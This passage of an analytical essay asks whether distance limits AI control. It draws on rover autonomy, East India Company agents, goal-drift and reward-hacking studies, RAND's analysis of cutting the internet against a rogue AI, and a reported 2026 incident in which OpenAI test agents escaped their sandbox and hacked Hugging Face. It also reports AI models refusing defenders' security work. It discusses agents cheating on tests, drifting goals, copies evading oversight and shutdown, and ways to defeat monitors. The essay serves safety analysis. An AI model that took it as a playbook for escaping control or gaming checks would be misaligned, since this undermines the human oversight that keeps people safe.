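Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude examined images taken from above, built a path out of ten-metre segments, and then criticized and revised its work. Claude wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

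The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't received showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the human drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve the time they spend planning routes, which could let them fit in more drives. Faster planning doesn't shorten the wait for data from Mars, though.

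An AI on board a rover wouldn't have to wait for signals from Earth. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, has suggested putting intelligent systems on rovers, helicopters and drones as well as on Earth.

### Repairing Voyager 1 by radio

Engineers have also rewritten software on Voyager 1, which is almost a light-day away. On November 14, 2023, the spacecraft stopped sending readable data, though it could still receive commands. The following March, the team sent a command that prompted one of its computers to return a copy of its memory. About 3% of the memory was corrupted, and NASA (2024) traced the fault to a single chip that held some of the code that packages data for transmission.

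Nobody could repair the chip, and no other part of the memory had room for all the missing code. The engineers split the code into sections, stored them in different places and adjusted them so that they still worked together. They also had to update references to the code in other parts of the memory.

They started with the code that packages engineering data, which they sent on April 18, 2024. The signal took about 22.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took just as long. On April 20, the team received readable health data from the spacecraft for the first time in five months. In *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, Tangermann (2026) reports that NASA had restored normal science operations by June 2024 and that engineers were still diagnosing the newer fault on November 27, 2026.

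The engineers spent much of the five months working out what was wrong with a 46-year-old computer that couldn't send a readable report. Light delay explains only part of the wait, since five months is long enough for more than 80 round trips at that distance.

### Crews who had to wait for an answer

Astronauts can make far more decisions for themselves than a rover can, but at present they don't often have to. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that the International Space Station has a large ground team available in real time to command the vehicle, solve safety-critical problems and guide the crew through complex work. In *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, Palinkas, Chou and colleagues define a crew's autonomy as how far it acts independently of the ground. They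 note that control of space operations still depends mainly on mission control, which does everything from setting the rules and schedule to solving problems.

Researchers have tested what happens when that help arrives late. NASA (2015) brought together studies going back to the Apollo missions, including trials in an undersea habitat, in the desert, on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, and in a simulated Mars flight called Mars 520.

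In a study on the space station, three crew members and their support teams on the ground completed ten tasks that varied in how new and how critical they were, six with normal communication and four with a 50-second delay. According to a NASA article that I-Connect007 republished, performance and mood were high without the delay, but mood fell with it, and crew members got frustrated when they needed to communicate quickly.

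*Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* reports that, in earlier research, delays of 50 seconds or more harmed well-being, team cohesion and task performance. It also suggests that one-way delays of only 4 to 12 seconds could make real-time support difficult or infeasible.

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) provides limited evidence because the study included only three people and four delayed tasks. The astronauts themselves said it had too few tasks and too few kinds of task. The delay was also much shorter than any delay to Mars. People may still try to hold a conversation when a reply takes 50 seconds, but they may give up and decide for themselves when it takes 40 minutes, which could be less frustrating or lead to worse mistakes.

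*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) used more realistic conditions, with a 20-minute one-way delay during a 21-day simulated mission. It measured controllers' performance, workload and stress in routine work and when something went wrong.

These experiments test how well crews work without quick advice, not whether they stay obedient. Still, they suggest which powers a distant controller would lose first. Mission control can set next week's schedule despite a 20-minute delay, but it can't talk an astronaut through putting out a fire. Similarly, an AI on Earth that governed Mars through human officials could set taxes and choose where to build, but it would have to let the officials handle a riot.

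### Supervision across a delay

The earlier formula, cT/2, fits this pattern. By that formula, Mars is too far away for anyone on Earth to steer a rover by joystick, but a plan that needs revising only once a day could be managed from up to 12 light-hours away, about three times the distance to Neptune. A machine can be reprogrammed from even farther away if it can survive until the new code arrives.

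Getting new code right often takes longer than sending it, as with the correction that Deep Space 1's managers held back. They were more willing to send new goals, because the software that would carry them out had already been tested for months. An AI that could test its own code quickly and reliably would lose less time to this step, but it would still have to wait for the signal to travel.

A single command, from Earth or from the probe's own fault protection, could also disable Remote Agent completely. A separate program handled all communication between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft, so it could cut Remote Agent off. Nayak and colleagues say this helped convince the mission's managers that they could easily recover control. An AI could put a similar switch on each of its distant copies, but if a copy's goals had drifted, the switch would have the same weakness as the expiring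 permits.

### Machines with no opponent

A serious objection to using any of these craft as evidence about an AI's power over people is that nobody was trying to stop them. Rocks and sand don't adapt to obstruct a rover, but people resisting an AI could study the machines guarding them and look for weaknesses.

Suppose a few hundred settlers on Mars want to take back a water plant from robots that behave like Perseverance. If the robots halt on loose ground, the settlers can spread some around the plant. If they halt when their cameras find no features to track, the settlers can cover the cameras with dust. If they depend on plans from Earth, the settlers can wait for solar conjunction. The bug in Remote Agent didn't appear in 3,000 runs on Earth, then appeared within a day in space. The bug surfaced by chance, but an opponent would search for faults like it and trigger them at the worst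 moment.

The tasks were also narrow. Perseverance drives, takes pictures and drills into rocks. For its drives, Claude planned a route of a few hundred metres over ground that engineers had already photographed, and people checked the route before the rover moved. To keep control of a settlement, an AI would have to work out who was lying, keep enough people at work to run the life support, and decide whether to punish or bargain with those who refused.

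Most importantly, stopping is usually safe for a spacecraft. Perseverance can sit on a slope for a week while people discuss what to do. Voyager 1 coasted for five months without sending readable data and was still in working order when the repair arrived. By contrast, a guard who stopped for a week would probably lose whatever he was guarding. Against an opponent, the time T in the formula depends on the opponent as well as the task, because the opponent will try to act faster than orders can arrive.

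This objection is right that a rover avoiding boulders doesn't show that an AI could hold a city on Mars. But the objection doesn't show that distance would protect the city, because whether a local machine has the missing abilities doesn't depend on how far it is from Earth. A program that could defeat resistance in Nevada wouldn't lose that ability on Mars if it had enough computers, robots and power there.

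Some of the caution in these missions also comes from limited computing hardware and the lack of replacements. Remote Agent ran on a 20-megahertz processor and could use at most 45% of it. Perseverance's commercial processor is more than 20 times faster than its main computers but isn't hardened against radiation. NASA has no spare Perseverance on Mars, so its engineers have good reason to stop the rover whenever something looks wrong. A controller with thousands of cheap robots could let them keep going and accept losing some.

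These craft also had no interests of their own. Before letting Remote Agent control a $150 million probe, NASA had to check that the software worked, but it didn't have to ask whether the software would start to pursue other aims when a reply from its operators would take 13 minutes. Anyone who rules a distant place through people, or through an AI that might change its goals, has to consider that risk too.

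## The Dutch East India Company and an AI that delegates to copies of itself

The directors of the Dutch East India Company faced that risk for almost two centuries. The Dutch state chartered the company in 1602, gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and delegated sovereign powers to it (Adams 1994, *Trading States, Trading Places*). Its seventeen directors, eight of them from Amsterdam, governed through a governor-general in Batavia, now Jakarta, who passed instructions on to trading posts from Persia to the Spice Islands.

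### Orders that took seven months to arrive

On January 7, 1661, the directors wrote to Batavia that peace with Portugal was close and that the company should do the Portuguese as much damage as possible before then. They promised to send six ships and 1,500 men to Ceylon. According to *Communication, administration and secrecy*, an online history of the company's wars, the letter arrived on August 10. That was 215 days after the directors wrote it and four months after the fleet had sailed.

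News travelled home even less often. Return fleets left Batavia only between late November and February, so the governor-general usually saved up a year's news for two long letters. The voyage home took about eight months. If a local ruler attacked an outpost in March 1661, the report would leave in December and arrive the following August. An immediate reply would reach Batavia in March 1663, two years after the attack.

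No radio link in the solar system is nearly that slow. Despite the delay, the directors could decide how many soldiers to send, choose who filled vacant posts and start a campaign on the other side of the world, but they couldn't help anyone respond to an attack.

The directors' influence also varied from one governor-general to the next. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who held the post twice between 1619 and 1629, was outraged when the directors tried to make a truce with the rival English East India Company, and his opposition eventually succeeded. Johan Maatsuiker, who held it from 1652 to 1678, let the directors decide matters as small as the size of a fortress. Political conditions in Asia had changed by then, so the two men's characters may not fully explain why Maatsuiker deferred so much more. But communication delay can't explain the difference, because letters took about as long to reach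 both men.

### Captains who traded for themselves

Historians have better figures on disobedience in the English East India Company. Erikson and Bearman's *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006) uses ships' logs and other records to reconstruct the company's voyages from 1601 to 1833. The company expected a ship to spend about six months in Asia, load its cargo and come home. Many captains stayed for more than a year, buying goods in one Asian port and selling them in another for their own profit.

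No captain admitted to private trade in the company's records, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. By that measure, 288 of 1,070 voyages (27%) between 1680 and 1764 were private trade. The share was 66% among captains who already knew at least four of the regions on their route and 26% among those who knew none. This supports the measure, because a captain trading without the company's help would have needed local knowledge.

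The company made its officers swear oaths and put up large sums as a guarantee. Edward Barlow, a first mate who complained about both in 1682, later became a private trader. London was six to eight months away, so any punishment would come years after the offence. The company leased its ships and paid a fee when they were late, and one estimate that Erikson and Bearman cite puts the cost at up to 36% of a season's profits.

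The Dutch company was stricter about private trade. Nierstrasz (2008), in *In the shadow of the company*, writes that it considered such trade illegal and even executed people for it. To send money home through official channels, employees had to lend it to the company, which repaid them in Europe. According to Erikson and Bearman, Julia Adams's 1996 study of the decay of control in the Dutch East Indies found that these controls broke down as the English company created more ways to send money home. Adams also criticized officials at the Batavia headquarters for protecting their existing income and failing to pursue direct trade with China. Batavia was much closer to the outposts than Amsterdam was, but its officials also had their own interests.

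### How much of the loss came from delay

Delay and self-interest are hard to separate because self-interested captains used the delay to cheat. A captain who cared only about the company's profits would have come home on time however slow the post was, while a greedy captain on the Thames would have had far less chance to trade unnoticed.

Delay alone caused some losses. London's information about Asian markets was many months old, so even perfectly loyal employees would sometimes have received orders to buy the wrong goods.

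Disobedience depended more on what captains stood to gain than on how slowly messages travelled. The English company regained control in the late eighteenth century, before steamships, when letters from London still took months. Its victory at Plassey in 1757 had given it far more resources in India. In the 1780s it reformed a system that had let shipowners sell captaincies to anyone they liked. Private trade also became less profitable as competitors arrived. These changes affected who became a captain and how much he could earn by disobeying.

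The companies' fortunes are a poor guide to how much the disobedience harmed them. Private trade linked previously separate Asian markets, and Erikson and Bearman argue that this helped the English company dominate them. Nierstrasz attributes much of the Dutch company's decline to war, rising costs and stronger rivals, and notes earlier research suggesting that corruption was relatively no worse in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth.

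Distant agents also controlled what the directors knew. *An unbelievable amount of paper* (Vriend, 2012) describes Carel Koenad, who ran the company's business in Persia in 1736. Koenad sent the directors 896 disorganized pages in terrible handwriting, with the important business information buried in the annexes. The directors admitted they had only skimmed them, and wondered whether he was making a mess on purpose to hide something. An AI could read 896 pages in seconds, but it still wouldn't know what the writer had left out.

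### A copy instead of a captain

An AI on Earth that wanted to run a Martian settlement could send a copy of itself. Suppose its goal is to have as many telescopes built as possible, anywhere. The copy would have the same goal, so it would have no reason to hide metal from the AI on Earth or lie about how much it had. The AI on Earth would still have outdated information about Mars, but it could leave decisions there to the copy, as with the tasks that need no coordination.

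This works only if the goal doesn't depend on who holds it. If the AI wants "to keep *me* running", each copy wants to protect a different machine, so even identical copies could fight over a shipment of spare processors. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, raises this problem for computer emulations of human brains, since each emulated person would pursue their own happiness. It suggests that designers could give a new kind of AI more suitable goals. But nobody intended a misaligned AI's goals, so they might well include a selfish one.

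Selfish copies could still make a deal in which one takes Earth and the other takes Mars. This would look more like two allied states than one ruler, and the alliance might break down. But settlers wouldn't necessarily be freer under a copy that had stopped obeying orders. The Company's directors couldn't always control what Coen did, which included exterminating some of the people of the Banda Islands and enslaving others.

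### Storing a goal without errors

*AGI and Lock-in* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument starts with digital storage. People pass on their values imperfectly, but a computer can copy a file exactly and can usually repair it if a few digits go wrong.

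The simplest repair method is a majority vote. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a step of a calculation wrong. If three machines do the same step and the most common answer wins, the result is wrong only if at least two of them fail:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

This is about 3 in a million, so tripling the hardware makes errors over 300 times rarer. In a long calculation, the machines vote after every step and start the next one from the winning answer, which stops mistakes from building up. The table shows how many steps they could do before the chance of any wrong result reached about 1%, assuming that machines fail independently and the vote itself never goes wrong.

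| Machines voting | Chance that a step goes wrong | Steps possible at a 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 million |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 290 million |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 80 billion |

Each extra pair of machines allows roughly 300 times as many steps, so the number of machines needed for *w* steps grows only in proportion to log(*w*). Each step runs on all of these machines, so total computing grows in proportion to *w* log(*w*). Forethought notes that better schemes exist. For storing or sending data, the best codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes while making a long message only slightly longer.

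The assumption that failures are independent matters a lot, because if there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a single fault affects every machine at once, adding machines can't reduce the risk below that. For example, a meteor that hits the building would destroy all nine machines. Forethought proposes storing copies in many places and replacing any that are lost, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Distance helps the AI here, since a meteor that hits the Earth won't damage a copy on Mars.

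### Goals can change even if every digit is correct

Error correction makes sure that a program runs as written, but it doesn't stop the program's goals from changing as it learns. Forethought makes this point and describes two ways it could happen. An AI's goals might be spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, so updating those habits could shift the goals. The AI might also define its goals using concepts whose meaning changes as it learns more about the world.

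Suppose an AI wants to earn high scores from human graders and has a copy on Mars, where there are no graders. The copy on Mars might decide that the settlers count as graders and force them to award it points, while the copy on Earth might decide that only the original graders count and see this as a waste of electricity. The two copies can disagree in this way even though neither has a damaged file.

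Forethought suggests several precautions. The institution could keep an original version of the AI in storage and regularly reset ordinary workers to it, so they have little time to change. Workers whose jobs need a long memory could have supervisors who know less about the subject and can block anything dangerous. For a hard decision, the institution could start several copies of the original, give them the facts in different orders and let them discuss their answers. If the answer depends on the order, learning may have changed what some of the copies want. A very cautious institution could avoid troublesome ideas altogether, or even stop all progress in philosophy.

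These methods could work on Mars without a link to Earth if the stored original and the supervisors were there too. But a guard that is reset every night forgets which settler lied to it the day before. It could leave notes for its replacement, but the notes might contain whatever had changed its goals.

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but admits it has no argument that rules out every possible source of drift.

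Supervision from Earth would be harder the faster the AI thinks. Suppose a copy's goals go badly astray after ten years of its own thinking. At 1,000 times human speed, those ten years take about 3.7 days, so by the earlier formula, cT/2, Earth could supervise it from up to 1.8 light-days away, nearly twice as far as Voyager 1. At a million times human speed, they take just over five minutes, and the limit falls to about 2.6 light-minutes, slightly less than the distance to Mars at its closest. Copies that fast on Mars would need supervisors there, and those supervisors would have to stay loyal without help from Earth.

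### Drift in today's AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in language model agents, though over much shorter periods. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) found that all the agents it tested drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and something in their surroundings pushed them towards a different goal. This seemed to be partly because agents increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the task as their record of it grew.

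Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had instructions to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent it messages urging it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions almost perfectly.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini and gave them the full record of the 30 steps over which it had drifted. Several began drifting too. Others seemed to recognize the right goal but struggled to return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a longer version where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

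Another of their tests is closer to the situation of a distant governor. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its instructions to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. If an AI on Earth sent new orders to a copy on Mars, the copy might give more weight to its own past behaviour than to the orders.

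Drift in one agent can also affect others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass. They were told not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

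An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents cheating after several rounds from 30% to 12%.

A broken link between planets would therefore stop a bad habit among an AI's copies on Mars from spreading to those on Earth, but it would also stop Earth from sending a warning.

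Some of Vaid's results are more favorable for an AI that wants loyal copies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated on a different problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated, not much above the 32% rate among agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat.

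This suggests that resets can work if the new agent gets only short notes. Menon and colleagues gave their agents the entire record, and the agents often inherited the drift. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

These experiments were very different from a copy spending ten years on Mars. Vaid's agents could make at most 20 tool calls per problem, and Menon and colleagues' simulations lasted a few dozen steps. The models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, were also fixed, so starting a new conversation would restore the original agent. That wouldn't work for a copy that kept updating its weights as it learned.

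The kind of goal was also different, because the agents strayed from instructions that researchers had typed in. A misaligned AI's own goals might be much more stable than its obedience to a prompt, or less stable, and these experiments don't test which.

### A misaligned AI would have an alignment problem too

Forethought's argument assumes that people have learned to give an AI the goals they intend. It explicitly leaves aside whether stable institutions would be possible after a misaligned AI took over. Such an AI would exist because its developers had failed at alignment, and it might not know how to align an AI any better than they did.

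The AI wouldn't need to solve alignment to make an exact copy of itself, since the copy would have the same goals whether or not anyone understood them. To make something different, such as a smarter successor or a small program that fits on a Martian digging robot, it would have to train or modify a new system and then work out whether that system had the right goals, which is the problem its own developers had.

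Forethought points out that a ruler without rivals could use slow and expensive methods, and could avoid building anything much smarter than a human. It could also refuse to upgrade at all. But an AI still fighting people, or racing another AI, might have to choose between a weak successor it trusted and a strong one it didn't trust.

Testing would help, but Forethought warns that a disloyal system could behave well in every test and misbehave only in situations that the testers can't imitate, including ones that unfold over a long time. An AI could easily test a successor's behavior during a two-week blackout by cutting off its messages for two weeks. To test its behavior over ten years out of contact on Mars, the AI would have to wait ten years or simulate Mars and its settlers well enough to fool the successor.

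Distance also complicates upgrades. Suppose the copy on Earth builds an improved version and tells the copy on Mars to install it. If Earth's copy has drifted, installing the update would spread the drift to Mars, but refusing a sound update would leave the two planets with different versions that might diverge. The copy on Mars would have to test the new version itself, and a drifted version might be clever enough to pass.

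### A copy that people capture

A copy whose goals never changed could still end up working for someone else. Settlers might seize the building that houses it, cut its link to Earth and feed it false camera images. It might then guard an empty warehouse while the settlers took over the water plant.

The AI could use digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from someone with a particular secret key. The settlers then couldn't easily forge an order from Earth. But if they got into the Martian copy's hardware, they might find its key and use it to send cheerful reports to the AI on Earth, which would be in much the same position as the directors reading Koenad's letters.

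Majority voting offers some protection. If five copies in different buildings vote on every important decision, the settlers have to capture three of them to control the result. But if all five rely on the same cameras, one false image can lead them all to vote for the wrong thing.

Forethought avoids most of these problems by assuming that its institution has uncontested military dominance and could watch everyone if necessary. This may be reasonable for an AI that already controls the Earth, but a copy that has just arrived on Mars with a few robots wouldn't have either.

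The settlers could also run a captured copy thousands of times on their own computers until they found a false message that it always believed. If the AI had kept all its copies identical to prevent drift, the same message might also fool the copies on Earth.

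## Cutting the internet to stop a rogue AI

Settlers on Mars could cut a local copy of an AI off from Earth by disabling a few antennas. Separating an AI's copies on Earth from one another would be much harder, because they could communicate through hundreds of undersea cables, more than a thousand exchange points and a growing number of satellites. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines whether the United States could separate those copies in an emergency.

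Vermeer calls an AI rogue if it operates outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend. In his extreme scenario, the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and it may be able to run without human maintenance. The authorities have already noticed it and concluded that it is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe for both humanity and the US government. He considers only technical responses with worldwide effect that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. This excludes smaller steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and plans that depend on long negotiations with other countries.

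### Routes, names and cables

The internet consists of separate networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, each controlled by one organization. Their routers use the border gateway protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If a provider withdraws its announcements, its cables and computers still work, but other networks can no longer route traffic to them.

A few large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, own the backbone that links the other networks. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Computers on the same local network could still communicate, and so could neighbouring networks with a direct connection. Vermeer doubts this would contain a capable AI, which might set up new routes through machines it controlled. The US government would also have to take control of nearly every Tier 1 provider at once,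 and most of them are probably based abroad. If it controlled only the American ones, it might be able to isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

Vermeer thinks it might be easier to attack the domain name system (DNS), which turns names like example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The system depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organizations run through nearly 2,000 installations around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

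If all the DNS root servers went down, people would lose access to websites gradually, because many other computers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day. The routes and cables would still work, though, so a program that had stored the numerical addresses it needed could carry on as before. A million IPv4 addresses take up only about four megabytes. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem" and doubts that losing it would do much to stop a clever AI.

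The most thorough approach is to disconnect the hardware. Networks swap traffic in buildings called internet exchange points, and counts range from just over 1,000 to more than 1,500. Undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents, and there were more than 600 active or planned cables in early 2025. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible in any useful amount of time.

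A smaller attack could still do a lot of damage, because traffic is concentrated. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. According to one 2016 estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic went through data centres in one Virginia county. But satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would survive.

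These slower or scarcer links would help an AI with some tasks much more than others. In the earlier example, a one-terabyte AI needed nine days to cross a 10-megabit-per-second link. At 10 gigabits per second, it would need about 13 minutes. A 10,000-word plan is about 60 kilobytes and would cross the slower link in a twentieth of a second. Destroying the best cables could make copying a thousand times slower but hardly affect coordination between copies that already exist.

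Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could impede a rogue AI's spread and coordination but is unlikely to be fully effective. A shutdown also wouldn't remove the AI from any computer. People would have to do that separately and organize the work without the internet.

The paper also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, so nobody knows how many computers it would destroy, but it could ruin the power grids that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

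Vermeer is slightly more hopeful about "hunter/killer" AI, a program that would track down and delete the rogue AI, though he calls the idea highly speculative. Such a program would need a working network to spread. In his example of a combined strategy, it is released before the internet is shut down.

### Eighty-eight days offline in Iran

Some governments have already cut a whole country off from the internet. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes how the Iranian state imposed an 88-day blackout. The Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), a review of Iranian posts on the social network X, gives the dates as February 28 to May 26, 2026.

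Iran's government had a much easier task than the one in Vermeer's scenario. It was disconnecting one country, through infrastructure it physically controlled, and it didn't need any foreign company's agreement. Even so, the disconnection seems to have had exceptions, since some of the people posting asked why certain institutions stay online during cuts.

Exceptions to an internet shutdown would be a serious weakness against an AI. A government fighting one would probably want to keep its army, banks and power companies connected, which are among the systems a dangerous AI would be most likely to have entered. Iran International's *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026), a Persian-language report based on messages from the public, says that in August, after the blackout had ended, some Iranians had access to an unrestricted service called "Internet Pro" and others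 paid high prices to get it illegally. An AI with money could presumably buy a connection too.

Satellites are another way around a shutdown. On September 30, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if the satellite internet service Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. This suggests that few enough people had Starlink in the spring for the blackout to work. But even a few terminals might let an AI get around a shutdown, because one terminal could connect a whole data centre.

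Cutting the electricity would at least affect the AI's computers directly, though those with generators could keep running until the fuel ran out. People would lose much more than the internet, including some of their other ways to communicate. One person in Tehran told Iran International that the mobile phone signal disappears some time after the power goes out.

Long disruptions harmed Iran's online businesses and people whose income depends on a stable connection. Sahebi (2026), in *The Internet Returned. Normalcy Did Not*, wrote that lifting the shutdown had not repaired the psychological damage. A worldwide shutdown would probably be worse. Vermeer expects it to also disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of power and water companies.

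Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that suspected cable sabotage disrupted service on islands around Taiwan and in the Arctic. An island that relies on one or two cables is far easier to isolate than a continent with dozens, so a plan to split up the internet would probably work best where there are the fewest people and computers.

### Which side a shutdown would hurt more

Governments often cut the internet during protests to make it harder for people to organize. In a conflict with an AI, a shutdown would hinder the people on the government's own side who need to organize.

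Suppose a shutdown isolates a region where copies of the AI are already running in two data centres. The copies still have their computers and local network. The CAP theorem limits the records they can share with copies outside the region, but they can follow a plan they received before the cut. Technicians at a local hospital can't download a repair for infected equipment or get help from the company that made it. If people in the next region find a way to detect the AI, nobody in the isolated region will hear about it for days.

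A shutdown would also cut people off from expertise. Every copy of an AI can have all of its knowledge, but human knowledge is spread among specialists in different places. A region might have a good electrical engineer but nobody who understands how the AI hides. To compensate, people would have to store instructions and tools locally before an emergency.

Human defenders may need AI models too. When an AI agent attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The models refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. During an internet shutdown, defenders could switch to an open model only if they had already downloaded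 one.

Without the internet, people can still drive to a data centre and turn off its power, deliver tools on a hard drive, or talk by radio. A copy of an AI with no robots can't repair a cooling pump or refuel a generator, so it may fail within days or weeks unless people help it. The effect of a long partition therefore depends heavily on whether the AI can survive without human maintainers, as Vermeer assumes it might. A long partition gives people time to cut off the AI's power and parts if it needs them to maintain it, but it gives an AI with its own robots and electricity time to eliminate the isolated groups one by one.

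Ending a shutdown would be risky too. Suppose it divides the world into 50 regions, and each has an independent 95% chance of removing every copy of the AI. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If one region misses a copy and everyone reconnects, the AI can spread again. The authorities could reconnect regions one at a time after searching each one, but they would struggle to be sure that no copies remained.

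### How far an AI got in four days

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, shows how hard it can be to notice a rogue AI before it has done much of its work. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing to see how well they could find and exploit security weaknesses. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment.

Most of the dates in the table come from Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The May entry comes from Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), and the June entry from Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

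| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | OpenAI agents use two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face, apparently without breaking in |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff decide that the test can continue |
| About July 9 | Agents try to leave their test environment |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has hacked it |
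| July 18–19 | OpenAI staff find signs of the escape in their logs |
| About July 20 | The two companies discuss the attack for the first time |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to Forlini, the attack began on July 9 and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and broke into four accounts on four publicly available services. They were looking for the answers to their test, and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers found evidence that the probing in May was part of the July attack.

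Distance on Earth gave Hugging Face almost no protection. If each of the 17,600 actions required a fifth of a second's wait for a reply from the far side of the planet, the waits would total about an hour. With a 40-minute round trip to Mars, they would total about 489 days. That delay would give a Martian settlement some extra time to notice an attack from Earth, but an attacker could shorten it by trying many things at once, or avoid it by getting a copy of itself running on a Martian computer.

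A worldwide shutdown would have come too late in July, because OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, three days after the break-in had ended. Vermeer's scenario starts once the authorities know about the threat, but discovering the threat was the hardest part in this case.

### Disconnecting part of the network early

The local measures that Vermeer left out might work better if people took them soon enough. An AI that started on one computer and doubled the number it occupied every six hours would be on 256 computers after two days and 65,536 after four. Stopping it at that point might require shutting down much of the internet, but on the first day unplugging one building would have been enough. This example is not an estimate of what the OpenAI agents could have done, because they were searching for answers, not trying to spread as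 fast as possible.

Early disconnection is also cheap enough to be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If a company loses $1 million whenever it disconnects a group of test computers, and each disconnection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster, the expected benefit is $10 million, ten times the cost. A government can't justify an 88-day national blackout this way every time something looks suspicious.

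OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause activity that triggers an alert unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. On June 27, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

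A national government would probably need longer to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant, discuss the options and then recommend a response.

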